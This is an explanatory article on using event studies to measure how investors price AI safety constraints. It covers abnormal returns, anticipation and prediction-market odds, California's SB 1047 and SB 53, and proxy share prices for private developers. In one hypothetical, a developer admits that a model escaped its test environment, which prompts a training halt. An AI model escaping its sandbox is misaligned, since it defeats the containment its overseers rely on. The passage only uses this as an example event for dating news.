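# Event studies of how investors price safety constraints on AI developers

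## What event studies measure and how a safety constraint can move a share price

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's market value. The researcher takes the return on the company's shares around the time the news arrived and subtracts the return expected without the news. Economists have used the method to study mergers, dividends, lawsuits and new laws. It can also estimate how investors think a safety constraint affects the value of an AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A safety constraint is any rule, commitment, governance power or pause that limits, for safety reasons, how such a company trains, releases or uses its models.

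Managers care about share prices, so if investors mark a developer down whenever it accepts a safety constraint, its managers have a financial reason to resist constraints. A constraint stops a company from doing something it might want to do, but it also changes what courts, customers, rivals and governments do. Some of those changes are worth money to shareholders, so a constraint need not lower the share price.

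### Why a share price contains a forecast

A share is a claim on part of a company's future payouts, so its price depends on how large, how soon and how risky investors expect those payouts to be. *Understanding Asset Prices* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2013) sets out the standard theory, in which the price equals the expected value of all future dividends, discounted so that a later dollar counts for less than an earlier one. In the simplest case, the price is d / (R − g), where d is next year's dividend, g is the constant rate at which dividends grow and R is the rate at which investors discount them.

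If a company will pay a dividend of $5 a share next year, and investors expect dividends to grow 5% a year indefinitely, the share is worth $100 at a discount rate of 10%. If expected growth falls to 4%, the price drops to about $83, although next year's dividend is the same. Much of the value of a fast-growing company lies in profits many years away, so a rule that will not bind until 2030 can move the share price today.

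Event studies rely on a limited form of market efficiency. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called the extreme form, in which prices fully reflect all available information, "surely false", because gathering information and trading on it both cost money. In a weaker form, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it stops being profitable. An event study needs public news to affect the price quickly and the reaction to be about right on average, but investors don't need to know what the company is really worth. If everyone overvalues AI companies by half, a fall on the day of a new rule can still show that investors think the rule is bad for profits, though the estimated dollar loss will be inflated too.

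There is good evidence that share prices adjust quickly to news. Fama reported that in studies using daily data, prices on average seem to adjust within a day of an announcement. The Academy reproduces a typical case, in which the shares of 88 American companies that announced their first dividends rose by about 5% around the announcement and then showed no significant abnormal movement. The best-known exception is that prices tend to keep drifting after earnings reports.

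It is less certain that the reaction is the right size. Robert Shiller found that share prices swing far more than later dividends can justify, at least if the discount rate is constant. Fama raised a related problem. Returns become more dispersed around news, and a study that averages over many companies cannot show whether some investors overreacted while others underreacted. This is less of a problem for an average over hundreds of dividend announcements than for a single boardroom crisis at one company, and most of the interesting events in AI safety are of the second kind. It is safer to read such a price change as a measure of what investors came to believe than as a measure of what the constraint will cost.

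### Abnormal returns and the two windows

The abnormal return is the share's actual return minus the return expected had the news not arrived. To estimate the expected return, the researcher measures how the share moved with a benchmark, such as a broad stock index, over an earlier stretch of trading called the estimation window. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the 120 trading days before the event as an example. The researcher then measures the reaction over the event window, which often includes the day after the announcement because companies and governments tend to publish after the stock exchange has closed. Researchers normally keep the two windows separate so that the news does not distort the estimate of the expected return.

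Suppose a developer worth $400 billion announces that it will withhold a finished model until outside testers have approved it. Over the estimation window, its shares moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the index. On the day of the announcement, the index rises 1%, so the shares would be expected to gain 1.2%. They lose 1.8% instead, an abnormal return of −3.0%. The next day, the index falls 0.5% and the shares fall 0.1% rather than the expected 0.6%, an abnormal return of +0.5%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −2.5%, or about $10 billion.

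That $10 billion is the part of the effect that investors had not foreseen. *Econometrics of Event Studies* (Kothari and Warner, 2006) describes the abnormal return as a measure of the unexpected change in security holders' wealth. If investors thought the announcement likely, part of the loss was already in the price.

Event windows of a few days are much more trustworthy than windows of a year or more. Kothari and Warner call short-horizon methods relatively trouble-free and warn that long-horizon tests have low power and depend heavily on the model of normal returns. Studies of stock splits, in which a company divides each share into several cheaper ones, show how unstable long-run results can be. *Long-Run Common Stock Returns Following Stock Splits and Reverse Splits* (1997) reported that shares beat their benchmark by about 7% in the year after a split and 12% over three years. A later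 study of 12,747 splits, *Long-run Performance after Stock Splits*, described the evidence against market efficiency as "neither pervasive nor compelling". So a claim that a developer's shares underperformed for a year after a safety pledge deserves little weight.

### From stock splits to secret metals to regulation

MacKinlay traces the method to James Dolley, who studied 95 stock splits in 1933 and counted 57 price increases and 26 decreases. The modern form dates from a 1969 paper by Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll, who examined 940 splits on the New York Stock Exchange. They removed the part of each return that came from the general market, aligned the companies by split date rather than calendar date, and averaged what was left. After accounting for changes in dividends, they found no abnormal returns following the announcement. Fama later admitted that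 the purpose was to show off a new database of share prices and so keep its funding. Kothari and Warner counted 565 papers with event study results published in five leading journals by 2000.

In 1954, Armen Alchian, an economist at the defence research organisation RAND, wanted to know which metal went into the hydrogen bomb, but a colleague with clearance refused to tell him. Newhard (2014) recounts in *The stock market speaks* that Alchian looked up who produced each of the candidates, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's had risen sharply. Alchian wrote this up, and RAND's management promptly told him to withdraw the paper.

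Newhard rebuilt the study from old newspapers. Lithium Corporation's shares closed 1953 at $5.125, stood at $8.875 on the last trading day before the test of 1 March 1954, and reached $13.125 on 23 March. They gained 28% in March, against 2.3% for the Dow Jones index. These prices do not match Alchian's memory of a rise from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test. Dolley had published an event study two decades earlier, so this was not "the world's first event study", as Newhard calls it. Even so, Struby (2024) confirmed the inference with more rigorous tests in *Explosive returns*, though the results depend somewhat on the estimation window.

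Alchian identified lithium as the bomb's fuel by comparing companies' share prices. If every metal producer's shares had risen, he would have learned nothing about the fuel. The comparison also needed companies for which the bomb was a large part of the business, so Newhard left out DuPont, Westinghouse and Monsanto, which were too big and diversified for the bomb's effect to show in their share prices. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is also big and diversified, so the effect of AI safety news on its shares will be hard to detect for the same reason.

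In 1981, G. William Schwert explained how share prices could help measure the effects of regulation. A rule that curbs a company's market power should lower its expected profits and so its share price, while a rule that shields it from competition should raise both. According to Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization*, many studies have since done what Schwert suggested.

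Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined twenty major regulatory changes in the United States since 1887 and found that stock-price tests had "surprisingly little ability" to detect any effect. Where it was unclear when expectations had changed, investors had generally anticipated the formal announcement. A flat share price on the day a much-debated AI law passes is therefore weak evidence that the law costs nothing. One way around this problem is to study an event that investors did not expect. *Impact of Regulations on Firm Value* uses Donald Trump's largely unexpected election victory in 2016 to estimate what companies stood to gain from lighter regulation.

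### Four kinds of event

News about safety constraints comes in four kinds, and it is a mistake to pool them.

- **Voluntary commitments** are promises a developer makes about its own conduct, such as Anthropic's 2023 policy of matching stronger models with stronger safeguards.
- **Internal governance shocks** are fights over, or sudden changes in, who controls a developer. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Altman was back within days.
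- **Pauses** are temporary halts to training or release, including halts that outsiders demand and nobody carries out.
- **Regulation** means binding rules from a government, such as the European Union's AI Act.

A commitment or a pause usually restricts one company and leaves its competitors free, whereas a law can bind all of them at once. A company's voluntary decision also leads investors to ask why it was made. Fama's survey notes that share prices tend to fall when a company issues new stock, and one explanation is that managers issue stock when they think it overpriced. A developer that halts a training run may likewise be revealing that its model did something alarming, or that the model is more capable than outsiders had guessed. The price reaction then mixes the cost of the halt with the value of that information. Regulation suffers less from this problem, since the company did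 not choose the timing, but more from the problem Binder found, because legislatures work slowly and in public, so investors can anticipate a law before it passes.

### Channels that pull in opposite directions

A constraint can change a developer's value through at least six channels. The most obvious is compliance cost and delay. At a discount rate of 10%, delaying all future profits by a year lowers the company's value by about 9% if nothing else changes, while a two-week delay lowers it by less than 0.4%. A technology share can easily move more than that on a day with no news, so a short pause should be nearly undetectable in the price unless investors take it as a sign of something larger.

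A safety constraint can also raise a share price by lowering expected liability. A developer that tests its models more carefully can expect fewer lawsuits and fines, and a smaller chance of an accident that ruins it. Customer trust may rise too, if hospitals or banks will only buy a system that someone has checked. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) studied a 1964 American law that forced many companies to publish audited accounts, and found that the benefits, as measured by share returns, substantially outweighed the cost of complying. The analogy with AI is loose, since the law reassured investors rather than customers, but it shows that a mandate can be worth more to shareholders than it costs them.

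Rules can also keep rivals out. La Croix and a co-author found that the shares of Japanese drug companies rose significantly when a 1975 law introduced patents on drugs themselves, not just on the processes for making them. A licence that only a company with a large legal department can obtain might similarly benefit the biggest AI developers. A new law may also help developers by reducing policy uncertainty. A reporting duty can raise share prices on the day it becomes law if investors had feared a ban, but lower them if investors had expected no new rule.

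The last channel is lower spending on computing. A limit on the size of training runs means fewer orders for chips and data centres, which is a clear loss for the companies that sell them. The developer saves cash now but may lose revenue later, so even this channel alone could raise or lower its share price.

Modest changes in the assumptions can turn a net gain into a net loss. Suppose a testing rule delays all of a developer's profits by six months, which reduces its value by 4.7% at a 10% discount rate. Suppose also that investors see a 10% chance of a disaster that wipes out the shareholders. If the rule cuts that chance to 5%, the net effect is a gain of about 0.6%. If it cuts the chance only to 8%, the net effect is a loss of about 2.5%. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to say which case applies, so theory does not predict whether the price will fall. This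 calculation also leaves out any harm to people who own no shares.

Theory does better with differences between companies, which is where Alchian found his answer. Each channel implies its own pattern of winners and losers.

| Channel | Developer under the constraint | Rival developers | Chip and cloud suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost and delay | Falls | Rise if the rule leaves them free; small ones fall most if it binds everyone | Little change |
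| Lower expected liability | Rises, most where legal exposure is greatest | Little change unless the rule binds them too | Little change |
| Customer trust | Rises | Fall if customers switch; rise if trust spreads to the whole industry | Rise slightly with demand |
| Barriers to rivals | Rises if large and established | Small and new ones fall | No clear change |
| Reduced policy uncertainty | Rises | Rise, most where the feared rule would have hurt most | Rise |
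| Lower spending on computing | Unclear | Little change unless the rule binds them too | Fall, chipmakers most |

Different mechanisms can move a share price in the same way, so a single price change is weak evidence of which one caused it. If a large developer's shares rose 1% when a licensing law passed, the gain could reflect lower liability, customer trust, barriers to rivals or reduced uncertainty. A simultaneous fall in the value of small developers would suggest barriers, but most small developers have no listed shares, so an event study could not measure the fall.

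## Choosing the events and dating the news

An event study of safety constraints begins with a list of events, and a poorly chosen list can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a researcher collects twenty pieces of AI safety news, none of which affected a developer's shares, and the shares' abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day. If the researcher keeps only the five events with the lowest returns, the average apparent reaction will be about −1.8%.

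Researchers who find events through a news search can end up selecting them by how share prices moved, which few would do deliberately. When AI shares fall, reporters look for a reason and cite a bill that hardly anyone had been following. They don't mention the same bill on a day when shares rise. A list drawn from headlines about investors' fear of regulation will therefore contain too many falls.

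### Building the list

The best protection against choosing events to fit the results is to write down the inclusion rule before looking at any returns. A rule for state legislation might cover any bill that would make developers test their largest models or publish safety plans, and count every floor vote, published set of amendments and public statement by the governor on those bills. The events should come from a record compiled without regard to share prices, such as the legislature's own. The list should include failed bills and routine procedural votes.

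This works less well for famous events. Anyone who followed the fight over Altman's dismissal in 2023 may remember roughly what Microsoft's shares did, and writing down a rule afterwards won't undo that. The researcher can still report the results for the whole list and show how they change under other reasonable rules.

The next step is to find the minute each item first became public. News sites often stamp their stories in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and overwrite early versions with later ones, so the time on the page may be hours after the first alert. If investors believed a leak, the news dates from the leak rather than the official announcement. If the news broke while the stock exchange was closed, the reaction belongs to the next trading session.

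Some events on the list will only confirm what investors already expect. Investors learn little from a signing ceremony if the governor has already promised to sign, and they know months ahead when a law will take effect. These events can stay on the list, but the researcher should label them as confirmations in advance and expect almost no reaction.

The researcher should also log other news in each event window before looking at the returns, to avoid searching for other explanations only on the days that spoil the result. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, give an example from the 2006 American midterm elections. A researcher using an event window that covered only election night could conclude that the Democrats' capture of the House of Representatives lowered the S&P 500 share index by more than 2%. If the window also included Donald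 Rumsfeld's resignation as defence secretary the next day, the researcher could conclude that the Democrats' win raised the index by more than 2%. Snowberg and his colleagues found no significant effect using their own method.

### The anticipation formula

A little algebra shows how much of an event's effect was already in the price. Let L be the value of a company's shares if a bill becomes law, N their value if it does not, and p the probability that investors give to the law. Before the news, the price is

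p × L + (1 − p) × N.

News arrives and changes the probability to p′, so the price becomes p′ × L + (1 − p′) × N. Subtracting the old price from the new one leaves

price change = (p′ − p) × (L − N).

The price change equals the change in the event's probability times the difference in value between the two outcomes.

Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of becoming law, the governor vetoes it, and the share price rises 0.4%. The probability has fallen by 40 percentage points, so L − N is 0.4% divided by −0.4, or −1%, which means investors thought the law would cost shareholders 1% of the company's value. Had the governor signed the bill, the probability would have risen by 60 points and the price would have fallen 0.6%. A study that ignored anticipation would have put the cost at 0.6% if it used the signature and 0.4% if it used the veto.

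The correction can introduce large errors when the probability barely moves. If investors had given the bill only a 5% chance, the same 0.4% rise would imply a cost of 8%. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies the whole price change by twenty, including any part unrelated to the bill. Events that changed the odds a lot are therefore better choices.

The formula also assumes that the news does not change L or N. Amendments break this assumption because they change the law's content as well as its chance of passing. If they change the value under the law from L to L′, the price change gains an extra term, p′ × (L′ − L). Suppose a bill would cost shareholders 2% and has a 30% chance of passing, which lowers the share price by 0.6%. The sponsor then softens it so that it would cost only 1.2%, and its chance of passing rises to 50%. The bill still lowers the price by 0.6%, so the shares don't move even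 though investors have learned that the bill is both milder and more likely to pass.

### Getting the probability from a prediction market

The probability p is hard to find. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 40%.

Snowberg and his co-authors tested the idea on the 2004 American presidential election. At about 3 p.m. on election day, leaked exit polls seemed to favour John Kerry. Over the next two hours, George W. Bush's chance of re-election on the betting site InTrade fell by about 30 points, and S&P 500 futures, which trade when the stock exchange is closed, fell by about 0.7%. Dividing the fall in the futures by the fall in Bush's chance implies that a Bush victory was worth 2.3% to the index. That night, as the votes came in, Bush's chance rose by 65 points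 and the futures rose 1.3%, which implies a value of 2.0%. Repeating the calculation for every half hour gave an average of 2.1%, with a standard error of 0.5%.

They then calculated what a researcher might have found without the betting odds. Combining nine plausible event windows with three guesses at Bush's initial chance of winning (30%, 50% and 90%) produced 27 estimates, which ranged from −7.5% to +12.8% and included 2.1% only once.

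Averaging over many events does not correct for wrong assumptions about how likely investors thought each outcome was. A study of presidential elections from 1928 to 1996 in effect gave the Republican a 50% chance every time and found no significant difference between the parties. When Snowberg and colleagues replaced the 50% with historical betting odds, the estimated gain from a Republican victory rose from 1.3% to 3.0% and became statistically significant. Assuming that every AI bill had an even chance would probably likewise lead a researcher to underestimate how much the bills would cost or benefit shareholders.

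Prediction markets help most over short periods in which the news clearly concerns the event. Over the whole 2004 campaign, a simple regression of the S&P 500 on Bush's odds estimates his effect on the index at as much as 24%, probably because a strong economy was raising both the index and his odds.

### Laws that pass in many stages

An election settles most of the uncertainty in one night, but a law may take years to do so. That slow pace helps explain why Binder could detect so little, even with daily data.

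A law's effect on share prices is harder to measure when the news arrives gradually. Suppose a law would cost shareholders 1%, and its chance of passing rises from zero to 100% in equal steps on ten separate days. Each step lowers the price by just 0.1%. The researcher can add up the returns on all ten days to recover the full 1%, but the total also includes ten days of unrelated movement. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the total has a standard deviation of about 4.7%. If the law were a complete surprise, the whole 1% drop would come on one day, when the standard deviation is only 1.5%. The European Union's AI Act is hard to study because it took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

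### Events that respond to markets or reveal a danger

Governments often regulate an industry because something has just happened to it. In late 1973, OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, quadrupled the world price of oil, and American policymakers responded with price controls. Oil companies' shares reacted to both. In *Studying Firm-Specific Effects of Regulation with Stock Market Data*, Smith, Bradley and Jarrell (1986) separated the two effects by working out how each should affect companies with different kinds of business. They found that shareholders gained from American oil production and from refiners' access to price-controlled crude, but lost from refining itself.

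AI regulation could easily follow the same pattern. A startling new model may raise its developer's share price, because investors expect it to sell, and also raise the odds of a safety law, because it alarms legislators. Anyone who saw the share price and those odds rise together over several months might conclude that investors welcome the law. Companies also choose when to announce news. If a developer announces a costly safety commitment alongside excellent earnings, the commitment's effect on the share price is very hard to measure.

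Researchers can sometimes use dates to separate the cost of a training halt from the effect of the bad news that prompted it. If a developer admits on Monday that a model escaped its test environment and halts training on Thursday, the researcher can treat these as two events, though investors may have begun to expect a halt as soon as they heard Monday's news. When a single statement reveals both, as can happen with training pauses like those of 2026, researchers can't use dates to separate the two effects.

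Comparing companies, as Smith and his co-authors did, partly solves this problem. A fault in only one developer's model should mainly hurt that developer and may help its rivals, whereas a fault that every large model is likely to share should hurt the rivals too, even though they have halted nothing. Investors can also infer such faults from government rules if officials have seen confidential test results, but they usually learn little about any particular model from a vote in a state legislature.

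### SB 1047 and the Sunday veto

California's Senate Bill 1047 was a serious attempt to put binding safety rules on AI developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). The final text required a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down completely and a yearly outside audit from 2026 (CalMatters, 2024, *SB 1047*). The state's attorney general could sue developers. The bill also placed duties on companies that ran large computing clusters, including cloud providers.

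State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, and the State Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate then approved the amended bill by 30 to 9. For an event study, the amendments of 15 August may matter more than these three votes. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges. CalMatters' comparison of the texts shows that the amendments also brought the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026. The amendments changed both what the law would cost and its chances of passing, and the simple formula cannot account for both.

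Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto California's AI safety bill. On 17 September, he spoke publicly of a possible "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He said the same day that the decision was still open, according to the briefing *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024). The remarks belong on any event list because they gave investors a reason to revise their estimates of the bill's chances twelve days before the veto.

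Prediction markets give some direct evidence of what people expected. On 20 September, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* put the chance of a veto at 77% and the chance of the bill becoming law at 23% (17% with a signature and 6% without). However, Manifold's traders use play money. Polymarket ran a real-money contract, but it attracted only 519 traders and $554,000 in volume, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*. That is probably too little trading for the half-hourly calculation that worked in 2004.

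Other estimates of the chance of a veto were available. In the forum discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, forecasters debated whether there was good reason to depart from Newsom's usual veto rate of 15%. KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills* gives rates of 15% for 2023 and 18% for 2024. An average over hundreds of mostly uncontroversial bills is a poor guide to this one, which OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi had urged Newsom to reject. Still, the choice of estimate greatly changes the result. If a developer's shares had gained 0.4% on the veto, the implied effect of the law would have been as follows.

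| Basis for the estimate | Chance of SB 1047 becoming law | Implied effect of the law on the share price |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's usual veto rate | 85% | −0.5% |
| Even odds in the forum discussion | 50% | −0.8% |
| Manifold on 20 September | 23% | −1.7% |

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September 2024, when the stock exchange was closed. *California's Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill, WSJ reports* (Dugar, 2024) attributed the news to the *Wall Street Journal*, which had cited an unnamed person familiar with Newsom's thinking. *Gavin Newsom Blocks Contentious AI Safety Bill in California* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) is an updated version timestamped 10:14 p.m. UTC, or 6:14 p.m. in New York. The first full trading session after the news was on Monday 30 September.

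The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq index each rose 0.4% that Monday, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 9/30/2024* (2024). Putting that 0.4% into the formula would be a mistake, because other news affected share prices that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street sets more records to close a winning September* (2024) reported that the biggest contributor to the S&P 500's gain was a 2.3% rise in Apple's shares. Schwab Network's *Stock Market Today* (2024) mentioned two other confounders. Comments on interest rates by Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, sent shares to their lows for the day, and Nvidia and other American AI companies wobbled as China promoted its own chipmakers. The news from China could have hidden a small gain from the veto.

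No event study of SB 1047 appears to exist, and one that looked only at the veto would have difficulty detecting an effect. If Manifold's odds were about right and the law would have cut a developer's value by 1%, the developer would have gained only 0.23% on the Monday after the veto, far less than a technology share's ordinary daily movement. Most of the adjustment would have come earlier, as investors gradually came to expect a veto.

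The veto also did not rule out similar laws later. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* that Newsom thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted". N, the value of the shares without the law, therefore already includes the expected cost of later laws. Suppose SB 1047 would have cost a developer 2% compared with no rules at all, and investors saw a 50% chance that an equally costly law would follow a veto. The gap between L and N would then be about 1%.

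N could even be lower than L. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued after the veto that Newsom seemed to prefer rules on particular uses of AI, and that these would burden the industry more than SB 1047 while doing less to prevent a catastrophe. An investor who agreed would have had reason to sell when the veto was announced.

At least one part of SB 1047 came back later. The bill would have required yearly audits from 2026. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

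### SB 53 and the signature that investors could see coming

California's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, was milder than SB 1047. Also written by Wiener, it requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Newsom signed it on Monday 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) provides a clear official date.

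That date is probably wrong for an event study. On 18 September the outcome was still open, and Newsom had until 13 October to decide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Weighs AI Restrictions as Congress Prefers 'Light Touch'* (2025). On 24 September, Newsom told an audience in New York that a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance", but he did not say which bill he meant, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). That article appeared at 3:13 p.m. New York time, 47 minutes before the stock exchange closed.

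Other reporters were more confident. Russell, in the *Sacramento Bee*'s *California Gov. Gavin Newsom says he will sign AI regulation*, took the remarks as a promise to sign Wiener's bill. Miller (2025), in *California governor prepared to approve AI safety bill*, named SB 53 at 7:20 p.m. New York time for the regulatory news service MLex. An event window for SB 53 should therefore open before Newsom's remarks on 24 September and include all of the next day. If the odds of signing had already reached 95%, a law that cost a developer 1% of its value would have lowered its share price by only 0.05% on signing day.

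On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the S&P 500 rose 0.3% and the Nasdaq rose 0.5%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 9/29/2025* (2025), as technology shares recovered some of the previous week's losses. Newsom had signalled support for the bill during that previous week. Neither the losses nor the gains are evidence of what investors thought of the law, because neither comparison removes the effect of other news. A researcher who ignored this could conclude that technology investors disliked the law by using the week of his remarks, or that they approved of it by using the day he signed.

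## Choosing a price that reflects the AI developer

An event study needs a share price, and for most of the time since 2023 the developers with the most at stake didn't have one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were private when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and when he signed SB 53. Google's parent company was listed throughout, but it makes most of its money from advertising.

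That changed in 2026, when SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, went public in June at a valuation of $1.765 trillion (*Anthropic IPO Preview*). Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT since 19 November. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and they closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI is still private. Altman confirmed in September that it had put off its listing to 2027 (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*).

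Some of the most interesting events happened before Anthropic was listed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, with Altman's support, but ANT did not begin trading until two months later. Researchers need a substitute price for events before the listing and for any that concern OpenAI.

### The share count behind Anthropic's value

Published valuations of Anthropic differ widely, even at the same share price. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion, while StockAnalysis's *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Price, Chart & News* gave $1.09 trillion. The lower figure is $83 times the 13.09 billion shares outstanding. The higher one implies about 18 billion shares because it uses a fully diluted count, which adds the shares Anthropic would have to issue if holders of options, convertible notes and similar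 claims exchanged them for shares.

The two counts can be roughly reconciled. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) put the fully diluted count before the offering at 16.94 billion shares. Anthropic then issued 1.10 billion shares to the public and 0.31 billion to business partners, which brings the total to about 18.4 billion, worth $1.52 trillion at $83 a share.

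Comparing valuations based on different share counts can make a gain look like a loss. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used the first day's closing price. Comparing its $1.3 trillion with AP's $1.5 trillion would make it look as if Anthropic had lost 13% of its value on a day when its shares rose 17%. *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (Euronews, 2026) gave a valuation of $2 trillion at that morning's opening price.

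| Reported value | Share price | Number of shares implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.09 trillion | $83 | 13.1 billion | StockAnalysis |
| $1.5 trillion | $83 | 18.1 billion | AP |
| $2 trillion | $111.50 | 17.9 billion | Euronews |
| $1.3 trillion | $97 | 13.4 billion | Bhuiyan |

Data services can be inconsistent too. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a price of $96, 7.58 billion shares and a market value of $1.27 trillion. At that price, those shares would be worth only $728 billion, so the count probably leaves out at least one class of shares.

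The share count affects estimates in dollars but not abnormal returns, which are percentages. A 3% abnormal fall from a share price of $97 is a loss of $38 billion with 13.1 billion shares and $53 billion with 18.4 billion.

### How a large owner dilutes the effect

A listed proxy is a publicly traded company whose shares stand in for a private one. The obvious proxies for an AI developer are the companies that own part of it. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, based on the smaller share count (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the offer price, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion about $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it could convert them all, so its current shareholding understates how much it stands to gain or lose.

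For OpenAI, the main candidates are the share prices of Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which held about 11% at the end of that year. Later share issues may have changed both figures.

If nothing else changes, the effect on the owner is

owner's return = (value of the stake ÷ value of the owner) × developer's return.

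Suppose the stake makes up 5% of the owner's value. If the developer loses 10% of its value, a huge loss, the owner's shares fall by only 0.5%. If the owner's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, its shares will move by more than 0.5% on about three days in four anyway.

To estimate the change in the developer's value from the owner's share price, the researcher has to multiply the owner's abnormal return by twenty, which also multiplies the noise. An ordinary 1.5% fluctuation in the owner's shares then looks like a 30% change in the developer's value. The table shows how the error depends on the size of the stake. All the numbers are illustrative.

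| Stake as a share of the owner's value | Owner's return if the developer loses 10% | Typical one-day error in the developer's implied return |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.2% | 75% |
| 5% | −0.5% | 30% |
| 20% | −2.0% | 7.5% |
| 50% | −5.0% | 3% |

Amazon is near the top of this table. If Amazon were worth $2.5 trillion, a round number for illustration, its Anthropic shares, valued at the offer price, would make up 6.4% of that. SoftBank is much smaller than Microsoft, so its OpenAI stake matters more to its shareholders. But SoftBank borrows heavily to invest, so its shares are also sensitive to credit markets. The Tokyo exchange also closes before New York opens, so news from an American working day can't affect SoftBank's shares in Tokyo until the next session.

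Company accounts can't replace a daily price. Between January and September 2026, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its private holdings, and Lichtenberg attributed most of that to its Anthropic shares. Amazon publishes such gains once a quarter, together with the results of its whole business, so researchers can't use them to measure how a particular announcement affected Anthropic's value.

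### When a constraint on the developer helps its owner

The owner's shares can move in the opposite direction from the developer's value. This is a harder problem than dilution making effects smaller, which a researcher could address by averaging over many events.

Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, rent it computing power, resell its models and sell their own competing models. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". If a safety constraint delays Anthropic's next model, some customers may switch to Google's Gemini.

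An imaginary cloud company is worth $3 trillion. It owns $150 billion of an AI developer's shares, and its own AI business is worth $300 billion. A constraint lowers the developer's value by 10%, which costs the cloud company $15 billion. Customers who switch from the developer raise the value of the cloud company's AI business by 8%, or $24 billion. The cloud company therefore gains a net $9 billion, and its shares rise 0.3%. A researcher who treated those shares as a simple proxy for the developer would multiply 0.3% by twenty, because the stake is one-twentieth of the cloud company's value, and conclude that the constraint had raised the developer's value by 6%.

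A law that binds every developer could cause the opposite error. If it reduced the developer's value by 10% and the value of the cloud company's own AI business by 5%, the cloud company would lose $30 billion, or 1% of its value. Multiplying that 1% by twenty would give a 20% loss for the developer, twice the true figure.

Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's supply contracts commit it to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. A short training halt would not reduce those payments, but it might reduce the fees that cloud companies earn from reselling Anthropic's models. Their marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

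Microsoft is an especially awkward proxy for OpenAI because it also owns shares in Anthropic. A setback for OpenAI could help Anthropic, so Microsoft's shareholders would lose a little on one stake and gain a little on the other.

### Chip suppliers and SpaceX

Chipmakers sell to all the large developers, so if one developer halts training, its rivals may buy the chips instead and Nvidia's shares may not move. Chip orders should fall if every developer has to slow down. Chipmakers' shares are therefore more useful for studying industry-wide constraints than for studying a single company's promise. Even then, they measure expected spending on computing rather than the value of developers. A rule that let developers earn the same revenue with fewer chips, for example, would be good for developers and bad for Nvidia.

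Several suppliers also own Anthropic shares. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and a subsidiary of the chip manufacturer TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of them alongside the public offering. Google spent about $10 billion, so the other six spent about $16 billion between them. Nvidia is far too large for its part of that purchase to affect its share price noticeably.

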